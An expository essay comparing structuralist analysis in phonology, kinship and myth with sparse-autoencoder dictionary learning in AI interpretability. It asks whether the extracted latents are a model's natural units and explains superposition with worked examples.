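# Structuralism and the search for natural units in AI models

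## What structuralists and AI researchers claimed to find

Structuralism was a programme in twentieth-century linguistics, anthropology and literary study. Structuralists explained languages, kinship systems, myths and poems as systems of units defined by their relations to one another. They took this idea from the study of speech sounds, where it had worked well, and held that the same kind of analysis could find hidden units in the rest of culture. The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss (1908–2009) became the best-known structuralist.

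Some AI researchers now make a similar claim about neural networks. They work in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute internally, and use a family of methods called dictionary learning to split a network's internal state into thousands or millions of components. On the more ambitious reading, these components are the units the network itself computes with.

Critics of structuralism objected that the analysts had put the units into the material themselves, that many analyses fitted the same material, and that no finding could count against the method. All three objections can also be made to dictionary learning. Whether they hold there depends on the evidence and on exactly what structuralists and AI researchers each claimed to have found.

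### Speech sounds, the model case

Colleagues of the Swiss linguist Saussure compiled his *Course in General Linguistics* from students' notes and published it in 1916, three years after his death. On Saussure's account, a linguistic sign joins a concept to a sound-image, which is the mental imprint of a sound, not the physical noise. The units of a language are therefore in its speakers' heads, but they do not exist before the language does. *Writing Between the Lines* (2026) reconstructs this part of the *Course* as arguing that thought and sound are both continuous at first, and that the language system itself divides them into units.

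A unit's *value* is its place among the units it contrasts with. Saussure's example was the French *mouton*, which covers both the animal and the meat. English *sheep* can refer to the same animal but has a different value, because English has a separate word, *mutton*, for the meat.

Linguists tested the value of sounds by swapping one for another and checking whether the word changed. Replacing the *p* in *pat* with a *b* gives *bat*, a different word, so English treats *p* and *b* as two units. The *p* in *pin* comes with a puff of air and the *p* in *spin* does not, but exchanging them never turns one English word into another, so they count as one unit. In Thai, the puff of air does distinguish words, so the two sounds are separate units. A phoneme is a class of sounds that a language treats as one unit.

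Two Russian linguists of the Prague school, Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson, went a level further down and described each phoneme as a bundle of distinctive features, properties that usually take one of two values. Jakobson, Fant and Halle, in *Preliminaries to Speech Analysis* (1952), opened with a section on "Resolving Speech into Ultimate Units". Six English consonants show how it works, in simplified form:

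| Phoneme | As in | Made with the lips | Voiced | Nasal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | *pill* | + | − | − |
| b | *bill* | + | + | − |
| t | *till* | − | − | − |
| d | *dill* | − | + | − |
| m | *mill* | + | + | + |
| n | *nil* | − | + | + |

A sound is voiced if the vocal folds vibrate and nasal if air escapes through the nose. The same contrast, voicing, is all that separates *p* from *b* and *t* from *d*. *B* and *m* differ only in nasality, while *p* and *n* differ in voicing, nasality and where the mouth is closed. These three two-valued features allow 2³ = 8 combinations, and English uses all but the two voiceless nasals.

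Every nasal in the table is voiced, so a listener who knows that a sound is nasal doesn't need to ask about voicing. Two yes-or-no questions identify *m* or *n*, and three identify any of the others, so the average over the six sounds is 16/6, or about 2.67 questions. The theoretical minimum for six equally likely sounds is log₂ 6, or about 2.58. Jakobson was attracted to this kind of economy, and in 1953 he analyzed the phonemes of Russian in the same way with Morris Halle and the information theorist Colin Cherry.

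A compact table proves little by itself, but phonologists also had better evidence, some of it from speakers. Any speaker of English will say that *pat* and *bat* are different words, but most have never noticed that they use two kinds of *p*. They can judge whether two words differ in their own language without any theory of phonology.

Sound rules gave more evidence. The English plural ending is an *s* sound after *p* and *t* (*caps*, *cats*) and a *z* sound after *b*, *d*, *m* and *n* (*cabs*, *lads*, *hams*, *pans*). The rule follows the voicing column exactly, even for *m* and *n*, whose voicing doesn't distinguish words. Speakers also apply the rule to words they haven't heard before. When the psychologist Jean Berko asked children in 1958 for the plural of *wug*, an invented animal, most of them added the *z*. Another rule follows the lip column, changing the *n* of *intolerant* and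 *indirect* to *m* before *p* and *b*, as in *impossible* and *imbalance*.

The physical evidence was good for features but poor for phonemes as separate segments. Phoneticians can observe features such as vibrating vocal folds and an open passage to the nose, which leave traces in the sound wave. But *The Phonemic Grail*, a review in the London Review of Books, pointed out that speech shows no clear boundaries between phonemes; even a word as short as *rail* is a continuously changing pattern of movement. The phonemes of English could not be identified with instruments alone, because one also has to know which differences its speakers use.

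### Natural units

The phonologists' evidence supports the claim that their units are natural, meaning that the divisions belong to the thing studied and not to the method. The segments of an orange are natural units, unlike the slices a knife makes. Units are more likely to be natural if people using a different method find the same divisions, and if the thing's behaviour depends on them, as the English plural depends on voicing.

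A unit can be natural to one system without being universal. English and Thai, for example, divide much the same range of sounds differently, and each division is natural to its own language. People often conflate the two ideas when they discuss AI. *An ontology of representations* describes, and disputes, a widespread optimism among interpretability researchers that reality has natural divisions and that any capable enough system will find them. A network's units could be natural to the network even if the world has no such divisions.

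In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) treat linguistic structures as "Real Patterns", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for regularities that count as real because they make a system easier to predict. This is a less demanding standard than the orange, because a pattern can meet it without being a separable part. Futrell and Mahowald see mechanistic interpretability as a way to find out which representations in a language model are real.

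### From phonemes to culture

Lévi-Strauss fled France for the United States in 1940 and taught in New York at the École Libre des Hautes Études, a school founded by French and Belgian refugees. Jakobson taught there too, and they attended each other's lectures, according to The New York Review of Books. Jakobson's *Six Lectures on Sound and Meaning* (1942) began with "nevermore", the one word Poe's raven speaks, whose seven sounds convey a great deal of meaning. Lévi-Strauss later wrote that he had been drawn to such ideas but had "neither the boldness nor the conceptual tools necessary to organize them properly" (quoted on Monoskop's page on the lectures).

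Lévi-Strauss claimed that culture, like language, has hidden rules that people follow but cannot state, and that the way to find them is to look for oppositions, contrasts such as raw and cooked that give each term its value. He applied this method to marriage rules and to stories, most famously that of Oedipus. According to *Structuralism*, Briggs and Meyer's introduction for anthropology students, structuralists also held that the mental processes behind these oppositions are the same in all cultures. The sociologist Simon Clarke, a hostile but careful reader, wrote in *The Foundations of Structuralism* (1981) that they sought an objective meaning that remains after every subjective interpretation, including the analyst's, is removed. He therefore took them to be looking for natural units of the mind rather than a convenient way to classify myths.

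Structuralism rose and fell within about thirty years. Lévi-Strauss published *The Elementary Structures of Kinship* in 1949, but he became a public figure only with *Tristes Tropiques* (1955), *Structural Anthropology* (1958) and *The Savage Mind* (1962). The movement peaked in Paris in the 1960s, when the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, the philosopher Louis Althusser and others developed their own versions. Criticism grew through the 1960s and 1970s. By then, Noam Chomsky's approach to grammar had displaced structuralism in linguistics, and structuralism survived mostly in the humanities.

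### Activations and directions

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. For each piece of text it reads, every layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, studied one layer of a small language model. Each activation in that layer had 512 numbers, one for each artificial neuron.

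Researchers first tried the neuron, which seems the obvious unit. But one neuron in Anthropic's model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". This is a different standard from the one above, because a division could belong to the network and still be hard for people to understand.

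Their alternative was the direction. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list, so that moving along it raises some numbers and lowers others in set proportions. Dictionary learning looks for a stock of directions **d**₁, **d**₂, … such that every activation **x** is roughly a constant plus a weighted sum of a few of them:

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Here **b** is the constant, and the weight *f*₁ measures how much of direction **d**₁ is present. For example, if **b** is zero and the stock contains the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), then the two-entry activation (3, 1) is 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second.

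Bricken and colleagues looked for up to 131,072 directions in the activations of 512 neurons. Their reason was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The usual tool for finding these directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units.

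Researchers often call the units of an SAE "features", but this name can lead readers to assume, without evidence, that the model itself represents or uses them. It is safer to call the units latents and to keep *feature* for what the model does represent or use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts something as a feature in this sense only if its activation predicts the presence of some concept and changing it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. A latent may or may not meet these conditions.

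### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that the latents of a good enough SAE are the model's own units, the ones into which its computation is actually divided. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explained that people had hoped for a set of units that is unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that no unit splits into smaller ones. They concluded that SAEs do not find such a set.

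Other papers treat the question as settled. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) states as fact that language models represent concepts as directions called features. *The Geometry of Concepts*, by Li, Michaud and colleagues, describes the output of SAEs as "corresponding to the universe of concepts represented by large language models".

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that because an SAE learns to rebuild its input accurately, the features in its code must also be present in the activations. This does not follow, because the same activation can be built from different sets of pieces. For example, (3, 1) is two parts of (1, 0) plus one part of (1, 1), but it is also three parts of (1, 0) plus one part of (0, 1). Accurate rebuilding shows that the SAE's latents together carry the information, but it does not show whether the network built the activation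 from those pieces.

The weak claim is that latents are a useful description of the model. Anthropic's public summary of its 2023 work, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, said there are "better units of analysis than individual neurons", which could be true even if those are not the units the model itself is built from. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They declined to choose, but took the appearance of similar latents in different models as a sign that features are more than convenient. Leask and colleagues reject the strong claim but still recommend SAEs as tools, and suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

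The two claims need different evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the example of a latent connected with sentiment. The latent may predict whether a text is positive, and an engineer may be able to use it to push the model towards cheerful answers. Neither shows that the model uses the latent when it processes sentiment without intervention, and only evidence of that would support the strong claim.

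Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues make the related point that the model may also represent refusal in other ways, across several layers, so finding one direction does not give researchers a full inventory.

### Earlier comparisons, and what a comparison can show

Most writers who have compared AI to structuralism were writing about language models themselves, not the methods for analyzing them. The literary theorist Leif Weatherby, in an interview with Manley about the book *Language Machines* (2025), says the models separate language from cognition in a way that earlier structuralist theories had described. Henry Farrell, reviewing the book in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025), found its pairing of Saussure and Jakobson with information theory less odd than it sounds. The philosopher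 Peter Wolfendale, in *Computation and its Connotations*, recalls seeing Word2Vec, an early program that turned words into lists of numbers, as the clearest vindication of Saussure yet. *Language Models as Semiotic Machines* (2024) makes a similar argument, and the sociologist Austin Kozlowski (2026) calls today's models a "proof of concept" for what structuralists attempted.

If these writers are right, relations among words are enough to produce fluent text, which would be a success for Saussure's theory of value. But it would not show that an analyst can list a model's units, since a network could work entirely by relations and still have no clear set of units.

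Comparisons of the two fields' methods are rarer. William Benzon, a literary scholar who had used Lévi-Strauss's tables to analyze *Sir Gawain and the Green Knight*, made one within weeks of Anthropic's paper in a blog post, *Distinctive features in phonology and "polysemanticity" in neural networks* (2023). He noted that English has between 38 and 49 phonemes, which Jakobson and Halle described with 14 distinctive features, and that 512 neurons can represent tens of thousands of features in the same way.

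In that version, neurons correspond to distinctive features. For the dispute about natural units, it is more useful to match the activation to the phoneme and the latents to distinctive features, because latents and distinctive features are both hidden components that an analyst proposes, while neurons are visible from the start.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) likens the recent shift in interpretability research to psychology's move from behaviourism to cognitive science. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether researchers should look for a single correct decomposition of a model.

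The history of structuralism is mainly useful for showing which tests to demand. Phonologists could support their tables of features with evidence that didn't come from the tables: speakers' judgements, rules that applied to the groups of sounds the features defined, and the vocal tract. Someone who claims to have found a model's own units with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should also be able to produce evidence that doesn't come from the SAE.

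A resemblance to structuralism doesn't show whether dictionary learning works or fails, because the approach that critics attacked in the study of myth had earned its reputation in phonology. AI researchers can also change one number inside a model, run it again on the same sentence, and see what comes out, which Lévi-Strauss had no way to do with myths.

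## How structuralists found units in kinship, myths and poems

In *The Structuralist Activity*, the French critic Roland Barthes (1967) described structuralism as an activity with two steps, "not a school, nor even a movement". In the first step, the analyst takes an object apart into units. The units must have something in common, so that the difference between them stands out. For example, the middle consonants of French *poison* (poison) and *poisson* (fish) differ only in voicing.

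The analyst then rebuilds the object from these units and looks for the rules for combining them. Barthes called this step "a kind of battle against chance", because recurring combinations are a sign that someone or something arranged the units. The rebuilt object is a model that shows the original's rules. Barthes counted Trubetzkoy's systems of phonemes as such models, along with the single folktale that the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp assembled from a large collection of Slavic tales.

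Barthes wrote that the analyst must discover in the units "or establish for them" rules. That wording covers both natural units and merely useful ones. Lévi-Strauss wanted natural units and looked for them first in the family.

### The atom of kinship

Lévi-Strauss (1958) argued in *Structural Analysis in Linguistics and in Anthropology* that kinship terms resemble phonemes, because a word such as *uncle* gets its meaning from its place among other kin terms. The obvious next step was to split the terms into features, as Jakobson had split phonemes. *Father* would become male, one generation up, in the direct line and not related by marriage. Other anthropologists later developed this idea as componential analysis.

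Lévi-Strauss rejected the analysis of kin terms into components. He wrote that a scientific analysis had to be "real, simplifying, and explanatory", and the distinctive features of phonemes met all three conditions. They exist in the speaker's mind, in the vocal tract and in the sound wave. There are fewer of them than there are phonemes, and a linguist can reconstruct the whole system from them. He thought the components of kin terms existed only on paper, made the kinship system more complicated, and did not explain where it came from.

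He turned instead to attitudes, meaning the behaviour that a society prescribes between relatives, such as respect or familiarity. Anthropologists had long puzzled over why a boy fears and obeys his mother's brother in some societies but can tease him and take his things in others. The British anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown had noticed that boys usually treat their fathers the opposite way, and explained this by descent. In societies that trace descent through men, the father has authority and the uncle is a kind of "male mother". The uncle has the authority in societies that trace descent through women.

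Lévi-Strauss (1963), in *Structural Anthropology*, the English translation of his 1958 book, objected that the pattern doesn't follow descent. He also thought that Radcliffe-Brown had cut two relationships out of a group of four. The uncle is the mother's brother and the father is her husband, so the analysis has to include how she gets on with each of them. Lévi-Strauss marked each of the four relationships with a plus if it was free and familiar, and with a minus if it was hostile or reserved. His descriptions of six societies give this table:

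| Society | Descent through | Mother's brother and nephew | Brother and sister | Father and son | Husband and wife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trobriand Islands | women | − | − | + | + |
| Cherkess (Caucasus) | men | + | + | − | − |
| Tonga | men | + | − | − | + |
| Lake Kutubu (New Guinea) | men | − | + | + | − |
| Siuai (Bougainville) | women | − | + | + | − |
| Dobu (near the Trobriands) | women | − | + | + | − |

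The signs summarize reports by earlier observers. Trobriand husbands and wives, for example, were openly affectionate, while a strict taboo separated brothers from sisters, and it was a grave insult to tell a man that he resembled his sister. A Cherkess man visited his wife only in secret, but his mother's brother gave him a horse when he married. In Tonga, a son could not touch his father's head or share his food, and a brother and sister could not be under the same roof.

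Lévi-Strauss stated the law as a proportion:

uncle and nephew : brother and sister = father and son : husband and wife

If the first two relationships have the same sign, so do the last two, as in the Trobriands and among the Cherkess. If the first two have different signs, so do the last two, as in the other four societies.

He also gave a stricter rule: each of the two generations has one positive relationship and one negative one. The brother-sister relationship therefore has the opposite sign to the husband-wife relationship, and the uncle's relationship with the boy has the opposite sign to the father's. The proportion follows from this rule. Four two-valued relationships allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The proportion alone permits eight of these, and the stricter rule permits four, all of which occur in the table. Anyone who knows how a man in such a society behaves towards his sister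 and her son can therefore work out the other two signs.

The people of Lake Kutubu traced descent through men and the Siuai through women, yet their rows are the same, so the line of descent does not determine the pattern.

Lévi-Strauss gave the name "atom of kinship" to a group of four people: a woman, her brother, her husband and her son. He held that people build all kinship systems from this group. It contains the three relations he thought any such system needs, which are those between siblings, between spouses, and between parent and child. His main argument came from the ban on incest. If a man can't marry within his own family, another man has to give him a sister or a daughter as a wife. The wife's brother, who is the son's uncle, is therefore part of the arrangement from the beginning, and his presence needs no separate explanation.

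Lévi-Strauss admitted that plus and minus were crude. A fuller analysis would need at least four attitudes (affection, mutual exchange, and those of a creditor and a debtor), and one relationship could combine several of them. He also allowed that a larger kinship system might hide the atom inside it. The Belgian anthropologist Luc de Heusch pointed out that one of the original examples was wrong, and Lévi-Strauss rewrote the passage in 1957.

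### Index cards and columns

Myths were a harder case, because anything can happen in them. Lévi-Strauss began *The Structural Study of Myth* (1955) by asking why myths from distant parts of the world are still so alike. He compared this to an old problem about language. Philosophers had tried to explain why particular sounds had particular meanings, and failed until they saw that meaning depends on how sounds combine. He concluded that a dragon or a lame foot has no fixed meaning either, and that students of myth should study how such elements combine.

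The units also had to be larger than words, since a myth survives even a bad translation. He called them "gross constituent units", or mythemes, and looked for them at the level of the sentence. His procedure was as follows:

1. Break the story into the shortest possible sentences and write each on an index card, numbered in story order. Each sentence states a relation, such as "Oedipus kills his father".
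2. Put cards with similar relations together, however far apart they are in the story. Lévi-Strauss called each group a bundle, and the bundles, not the single sentences, were his true units.
3. Lay the cards out so that the story runs from left to right and top to bottom, with one bundle in each column.
4. Find what the cards in each column have in common, and then how the columns are related.
5. Do the same for every other version of the myth and compare the charts.

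He illustrated the layout with a string of numbers that begins 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 2, 3. One starts a new row whenever the number drops, as it does after the 8, and keeps all the 1s in one column, all the 2s in the next, and so on. He also compared the finished chart to an orchestral score, where the melody runs across the page and the harmony runs down it. (Another of his comparisons was with an observer who works out a deck of cards by watching a fortune-teller.)

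The cards of a myth don't come numbered by kind, so the analyst has to try several arrangements. Lévi-Strauss proposed three checks for choosing among them:

- **Economy of explanation.** A good arrangement explains the story with as little as possible.
- **Unity of solution.** One solution accounts for the whole, without a separate explanation for each part.
- **Reconstruction.** The analyst can rebuild the whole from a fragment, and later stages from earlier ones.

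He gave no way of scoring an arrangement on these checks, and described the search as trial and error.

His example was the Greek myth of Oedipus, which he began several generations before Oedipus himself. Cadmus, the founder of Thebes, kills a dragon and sows its teeth, and armed men called the Spartoi grow from the ground. Oedipus, a descendant of Cadmus, unknowingly kills his father and marries his mother. His sons then kill each other in a war over the city, and his daughter Antigone defies the new king to bury one of them. Lévi-Strauss arranged the events like this:

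| Blood relations overrated | Blood relations underrated | Monsters slain | Difficulty walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmus looks for his sister Europa, whom Zeus has carried off | | | |
| | | Cadmus kills the dragon | |
| | The Spartoi kill one another | | |
| | | | Labdacus, grandfather of Oedipus: "lame" (?) |
| | Oedipus kills his father, Laius | | Laius: "left-sided" (?) |
| | | Oedipus destroys the Sphinx | Oedipus: "swollen foot" (?) |
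| Oedipus takes Jocasta, his mother, as his wife | | | |
| | Eteocles kills Polynices, his brother | | |
| Antigone defies the ban and buries Polynices, her brother | | | |

The first two columns are opposites. In the first, people are too close to their relatives, and in the second they kill them. The last column lists names, and the question marks are Lévi-Strauss's own. He argued that the derivation of each name didn't need to be certain, because all the suggested meanings involve trouble walking or standing upright.

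Lévi-Strauss linked the last two columns through Greek myths about people born from the earth, such as the Spartoi. The dragon has to die before they can be born, and the Sphinx, which he also took to be a creature of the earth, will not let people live. Because men defeat these monsters, he read the third column as a denial that human beings come from the earth.

Lévi-Strauss used North American myths to interpret the fourth column. In the myths of the Pueblo peoples of the Southwest, the beings who lead humanity out of the ground are lame, and in a Kwakiutl story from the Pacific coast, people who return from inside an earth monster limp or trip sideways. He concluded that people born from the earth typically walk badly in myths, and that the names in the fourth column therefore affirm that humans come from the earth, which the third column denies.

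He could now write another proportion, in which the fourth column is to the third as the first is to the second. In the next paragraph he reversed the two earth-related terms, so their order seems to matter less than the fact that each pair consists of a claim and its contrary.

According to Lévi-Strauss, the Oedipus myth deals with a contradiction between the Greek religious belief that humanity grew from the earth like a plant and the knowledge that a child comes from a man and a woman. The myth can't resolve this contradiction, but it replaces the question "born from one or born from two?" with one that people know from family life, "born from different or born from same?" Because social life contains the same kind of contradiction as the theory of human origins, people can believe the theory even though experience is against it.

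Lévi-Strauss became more cautious about his Oedipus example over time. In 1955 he wrote that the late, literary form in which the story survives would strengthen his demonstration. By the 1963 translation, he had replaced this claim with a warning that the technique was probably not legitimate for Oedipus, and compared himself to a street peddler showing onlookers how a mechanical toy works.

### Versions, mediators and a formula

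Scholars of myth had spent much of their effort looking for the original version. Lévi-Strauss defined a myth as all of its versions together, so none was the true one, and he included Freud's version of the Oedipus myth. He believed that the earliest versions of that myth lacked Jocasta's suicide and Oedipus's blinding of himself, although Oedipus's mother hangs herself in Homer's *Odyssey*. He thought he could easily add both events to his chart, the suicide to the third column and the blinding to the fourth.

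He tested the method more seriously on the origin myth of the Zuni, a Pueblo people of New Mexico, using every version that anthropologists had recorded. In three of them, the Zuni's ancestors fight a people called the Kyanakwe. The versions differ on whether the gods side with the ancestors, and on whether the ancestors string their bows with plant fibre, which he associated with farming, or with animal sinew, which he associated with hunting:

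| | Cushing's version | Parsons's version | Stevenson's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gods on the ancestors' side | − | + | + |
| Ancestors use plant fibre | − | − | + |

The versions of the myth form a series, much like a table of phonemes, that runs from the least to the most favourable for the ancestors. Each version differs from its neighbour in one feature. Lévi-Strauss claimed that all the known versions of any myth could be ordered in a similar series, with the two at the ends mirroring each other.

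Lévi-Strauss often found a third term, which he called a mediator, between the opposites in a myth. His best-known example concerns the trickster, a clever and unreliable character who is almost always a coyote or a raven in North American stories. His analysis starts with life and death, which have nothing between them. Myth-tellers replace this pair with farming and warfare, which have hunting between them, since hunting provides food like farming but kills like war. They then replace farming and hunting with plant-eating animals and beasts of prey.

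Animals that eat carrion, such as coyotes and ravens, come between these two. They eat meat, as beasts of prey do, but like farmers they don't kill what they eat. According to Lévi-Strauss, the trickster is so ambiguous because a mediator keeps something of both sides. He gave other examples of terms in a similar position, such as mist between sky and earth, and ashes between the hearth and the roof.

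Near the end of the essay he offered a formula for every myth. If *x*(*a*) stands for a term *a* with a function *x*, it reads:

*x*(*a*) : *y*(*b*) ≃ *x*(*b*) : *a*⁻¹(*y*)

The sign ≃ means that the two sides are equivalent in some sense, and *a*⁻¹ is the opposite of *a*. The left side has two terms, *a* and *b*, and two functions, *x* and *y*. On the right, *b* has the function *x*, *a* has turned into its opposite and become a function, and *y* has become a term.

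*On the canonical formula of C Lévi-Strauss, II* (Morava, 2020) cites an example from a study of mass rape in ethnic conflict. In it, *x* stands for marriage, *a* for solidarity, *y* for rape and *b* for hostility. The left side of the formula pairs marriage with solidarity and rape with hostility. The right side pairs marriage with hostility, and rape with dissociation, the opposite of solidarity.

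Lévi-Strauss called the formula approximate and expected others to refine it. Morava noted that it could be read as holding for any choice of terms and functions or only for some. Morava's earlier paper, *On the canonical formula of C. Lévi-Strauss* (2003), had proposed the second reading, that in a large enough body of myths, one can find two characters and two functions that change places in this way.

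The mathematician Morava also found that the quaternion group behaves as the formula requires. This group has eight elements, and the order of multiplication matters, so *i* times *j* is *k* but *j* times *i* is −*k*. One symmetry of the group sends *i* to *k*, *k* to *j*, and *j* to −*i*, the opposite of *i*. If *a* is *i*, *b* is *k* and *y* is *j*, these are the formula's three replacements. This shows that the formula is consistent, but not that any myth follows it. Segura (2026), in *Computable Structuralism*, proposed treating versions of a story as small programs and using the formula to check whether an analyst has chosen the oppositions correctly.

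### A sonnet divided four ways

In 1962 Jakobson and Lévi-Strauss published a joint analysis of Charles Baudelaire's sonnet "Les Chats" ("The Cats"). In the poem, lovers and scholars grow fond of cats in middle age. The cats seek silence and darkness, and Erebus, the underworld, would have taken them for its funeral horses if they could have given up their pride. They lie like sphinxes in the desert, and specks of gold shine in their eyes.

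Jakobson and Lévi-Strauss went through the sonnet's sounds, rhymes and grammar almost word by word and found that the type of rhyme matched grammatical number. French verse distinguishes feminine rhymes, which end in a mute *e*, from masculine rhymes, which don't. All eight lines with feminine rhymes end in a plural, such as *ténèbres* (darkness) or *solitudes*, and all six with masculine rhymes end in a singular, such as *maison* (house). Every line ends in a noun or an adjective, and all the line-ending nouns are feminine in gender.

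They also divided the poem in four different ways, which *Structuralist Poetics* (2007) lists:

| Division | Lines |
|---|---|
| Three parts | 1–4, 5–8, 9–14 |
| Two parts | 1–8, 9–14 |
| Crossed pairs | 1–4 with 12–14, and 5–8 with 9–11 |
| Two groups of six around a couplet | 1–6, 7–8, 9–14 |

The first division follows the sentences, with one sentence in each part. The third depends on whether the cats act. In the outer pair they are acted on, since lovers and scholars love them at the beginning and gold lights up their eyes at the end. In the inner pair they are the grammatical subject, seeking the dark and then taking the pose of sphinxes.

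In the fourth division, Jakobson and Lévi-Strauss treated lines 7 and 8 as a bridge from the ordinary cats of the opening to the mythical ones of the ending. These lines describe only what Erebus would have done. They held that all four divisions operate in the poem at once and make it an "absolute object", complete in itself. The critic Michael Riffaterre replied in 1966 that readers can't perceive many of these patterns.

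### Why people found it attractive

Lévi-Strauss thought earlier explanations of myth were too easy. If a people's myths feature an evil grandmother, he wrote, someone will say that grandmothers in that society are evil. If the grandmothers are actually kind, the same person will say the myth gives an outlet to repressed feelings. He claimed that his own method brought "some kind of order to what was previously chaos". It gave a reason for details that had seemed pointless, such as the trickster being a coyote. Anyone who distrusted a chart could also go back to the story and rearrange the cards.

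It also gave anthropologists a way to compare societies that had little in common on the surface. They no longer needed to find the same custom or character in two places, because a consistent reversal would do as well. Cinderella and Ash-Boy, a figure in Native American stories, show how this worked:

| | Cinderella | Ash-Boy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | female | male |
| Family | two families, because her father has remarried | none |
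| Looks | pretty | ugly |
| Love | nobody loves her | loves a girl who doesn't love him |
| Transformation | gains fine clothes | loses his ugliness |

Someone looking for shared details would see only that both characters are poor, are associated with ashes, and marry above their station. Lévi-Strauss thought the regular inversion showed that the two stories were related, and that recent borrowing couldn't explain it.

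Lévi-Strauss made the same kind of comparison between a myth and a ritual. The Pawnee of the Great Plains told of a boy who becomes pregnant, but had no ritual that matched the story. Lévi-Strauss found the counterpart among neighbouring peoples, the Mandan, Hidatsa and Blackfoot, whose men bought their way into a series of societies organized by age. The buyer, called the "son", brought his wife to the seller, called the "father", for real or symbolic intercourse. In the myth, the father figure comes with a wife, and the son has the attributes of both sexes. Lévi-Strauss concluded that the Pawnee myth reversed a ritual system the Pawnee themselves didn't have. Other anthropologists later disputed his study of Asdiwal, a hero of the Tsimshian people of the Pacific coast, which also depended on reversals of real customs.

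Structuralists also hoped to find a few structures behind the kinship systems of many societies. *On the category of structure species* (2022) reports that Lévi-Strauss met the mathematician André Weil in New York in 1943, and that Weil then described marriage rules with group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Scholars in the humanities were excited that a leading mathematician could work on their material.

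The largest comparison was *Mythologiques*, four volumes that Lévi-Strauss published between 1964 and 1971. He started from the myths of the Bororo in Brazil and worked north to the Pacific coast of Canada, linking hundreds of stories through oppositions such as raw and cooked, or fire and water. In his analysis, cooking fire mediates between the sky and the earth. He argued that systematic replacements could turn one group of myths into another. For example, edible pigs in a myth about the origin of meat play the same part as feathers in a myth about the origin of ornaments. The study *Myth and Language* expresses many reservations about this work but calls it a "giant advance" in the power to analyze myths.

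By 1966 Lévi-Strauss was the leading anthropologist in France, according to the British Academy's memoir *Claude Lévi-Strauss*. His work appealed to people partly because he seemed to be turning the humanities into a science. He imagined a machine that would compute every possible system of speech sounds and arrange them like the periodic table, with places for languages that had died out or did not exist yet.

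Lévi-Strauss used cardboard cards to analyse myths. One version of average length took several hundred cards, which he wanted to sort on upright boards two metres long. Comparing many versions would have required punched cards and IBM equipment. He had little hope of getting these in Paris, and he ended his 1955 description of the method by inviting a better-equipped American group to start its own project.

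## How dictionary learning extracts features from a model

Lévi-Strauss started from sentences that anyone could read. Interpretability researchers start from activations, where the only visible units are single numbers.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Researchers had a reason to expect single neurons to have clear meanings. At some points in a network, each number in the activation passes separately through a simple function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that this encourages features to line up with neurons. In the image-recognition network InceptionV1, some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve. But another responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

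At other points in the model, there is little reason to look at single numbers. A language model's layers pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Engineers could blend these numbers by a fixed rule and adjust the layers to compensate, and the model would give the same answers even though every number in the stream would be different.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to prevent neurons from mixing meanings by training models in which only a few neurons, or even just one, could be active at a time. The neurons still mixed meanings. To see why, suppose a text has four equally common kinds of context, A to D, and each kind always has its own next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off.

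If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts A correctly and splits its probability evenly among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty for bad predictions, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

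### How three features fit into two numbers

The superposition hypothesis gives another reason for mixed neurons, which is a shortage of space. Take an activation of only two numbers, and three features whose directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

**d**₁ = (1, 0)  **d**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  **d**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the activation is (1, 0). The next layer can measure each feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products. This gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others. The negative readings are interference, which occurs because the directions aren't at right angles. A ReLU turns them into zeros, leaving the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

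The readings are inaccurate when more than one feature is present. If the first and second are both present with a strength of 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, so the next layer receives the right two features at half their strength. If all three are present with a strength of 1, their directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if there were no features.

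The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. For example, if each of the three is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 95% of the activations that contain any feature contain just one.

Each of the two numbers here responds to more than one feature. The first is positive for one feature and negative for the other two, and the second is positive for one feature and negative for another. Someone studying either number alone would find that it responds to unrelated things.

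An activation made up of *n* numbers allows only *n* directions exactly at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

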